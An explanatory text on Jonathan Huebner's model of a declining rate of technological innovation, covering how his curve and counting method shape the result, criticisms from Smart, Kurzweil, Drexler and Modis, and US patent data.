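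In Huebner's model, technology kept advancing after the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873. World population grew faster than that rate fell, so people produced more innovations in the 20th century than in the 19th. His equation implies about 20 innovations a year worldwide in 1873, a peak of about 40 around 1980, and 34 in 2004. Huebner measured the level of technology by adding up all innovations. He put it at 85% of its eventual limit in 2004 and projected 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038. Even in this pessimistic model, technology approaches a plateau gradually and never declines.

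The limit follows largely from Huebner's choice of curve. The area under a bell curve is finite, so the total number of innovations must be too. If the yearly number instead fell in inverse proportion to the time since the peak, it would still decline towards zero, but the total would grow without limit.

He also measures the level of technology by counting every innovation as one unit, so a constant number of innovations per year produces linear growth by definition. If each innovation instead raised the level by 0.05%, the 34 innovations in 2004 would have raised it by 1.7%, and 34 innovations every year would produce exponential growth.

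#### Smart's criticism

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted that innovation might seem to be slowing, but argued that it was really speeding up, with more and more progress taking place inside machines, where people do not notice it. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) illustrates Smart's point with cars. A history may list the car as one invention, although a Toyota Prius contains very different technology from a Ford Model T. Huebner replied that a development that historians of technology miss is probably minor.

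That reply is too hasty. Thousands of small improvements can make a machine far better even if none of them belongs in a history book. But Huebner's list also includes some small steps, such as 37 events from space shuttle missions, and he points out that leaving out such minor improvements would make the recent decline look steeper.

Kurzweil called the list arbitrary. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested measuring capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computing instead, and said that only some of these had followed exponential trends. Huebner's results do agree with other lists. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. This agreement is limited confirmation, because people who compile such lists may all overlook the same kinds of progress.

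The rate per person may also have fallen because of where the population grew. In *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), the physicist Theodore Modis argued that people who produce innovations make up a shrinking share of the world's population. Huebner had tried to avoid this problem by looking separately at patents granted to US residents. Patents per person peaked around 1915, had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Smart added more recent data and found that the rate had returned to 95% of the peak.

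This recovery is hard to reconcile with a bell curve, which does not rise again after its peak. But patents from different periods are hard to compare, and even a full recovery would mean only that Americans were patenting at the same rate per person as 90 years earlier, despite much more education and research.

In 2005, Modis thought the world was changing as fast as it ever would, with as much change ahead as behind. He therefore expected neither endless exponential growth nor a sudden end to innovation. His view would put the world at the midpoint of an S-curve. Someone living at that point would see progress slow for the rest of their life, even though technology was still far from its peak.

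Huebner also considered that innovation might be slowing because of the limits of the human brain rather than the limits of technology. He named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again. His data end in 2003, nine years before the rise of deep learning, so they cannot show whether AI has done so.
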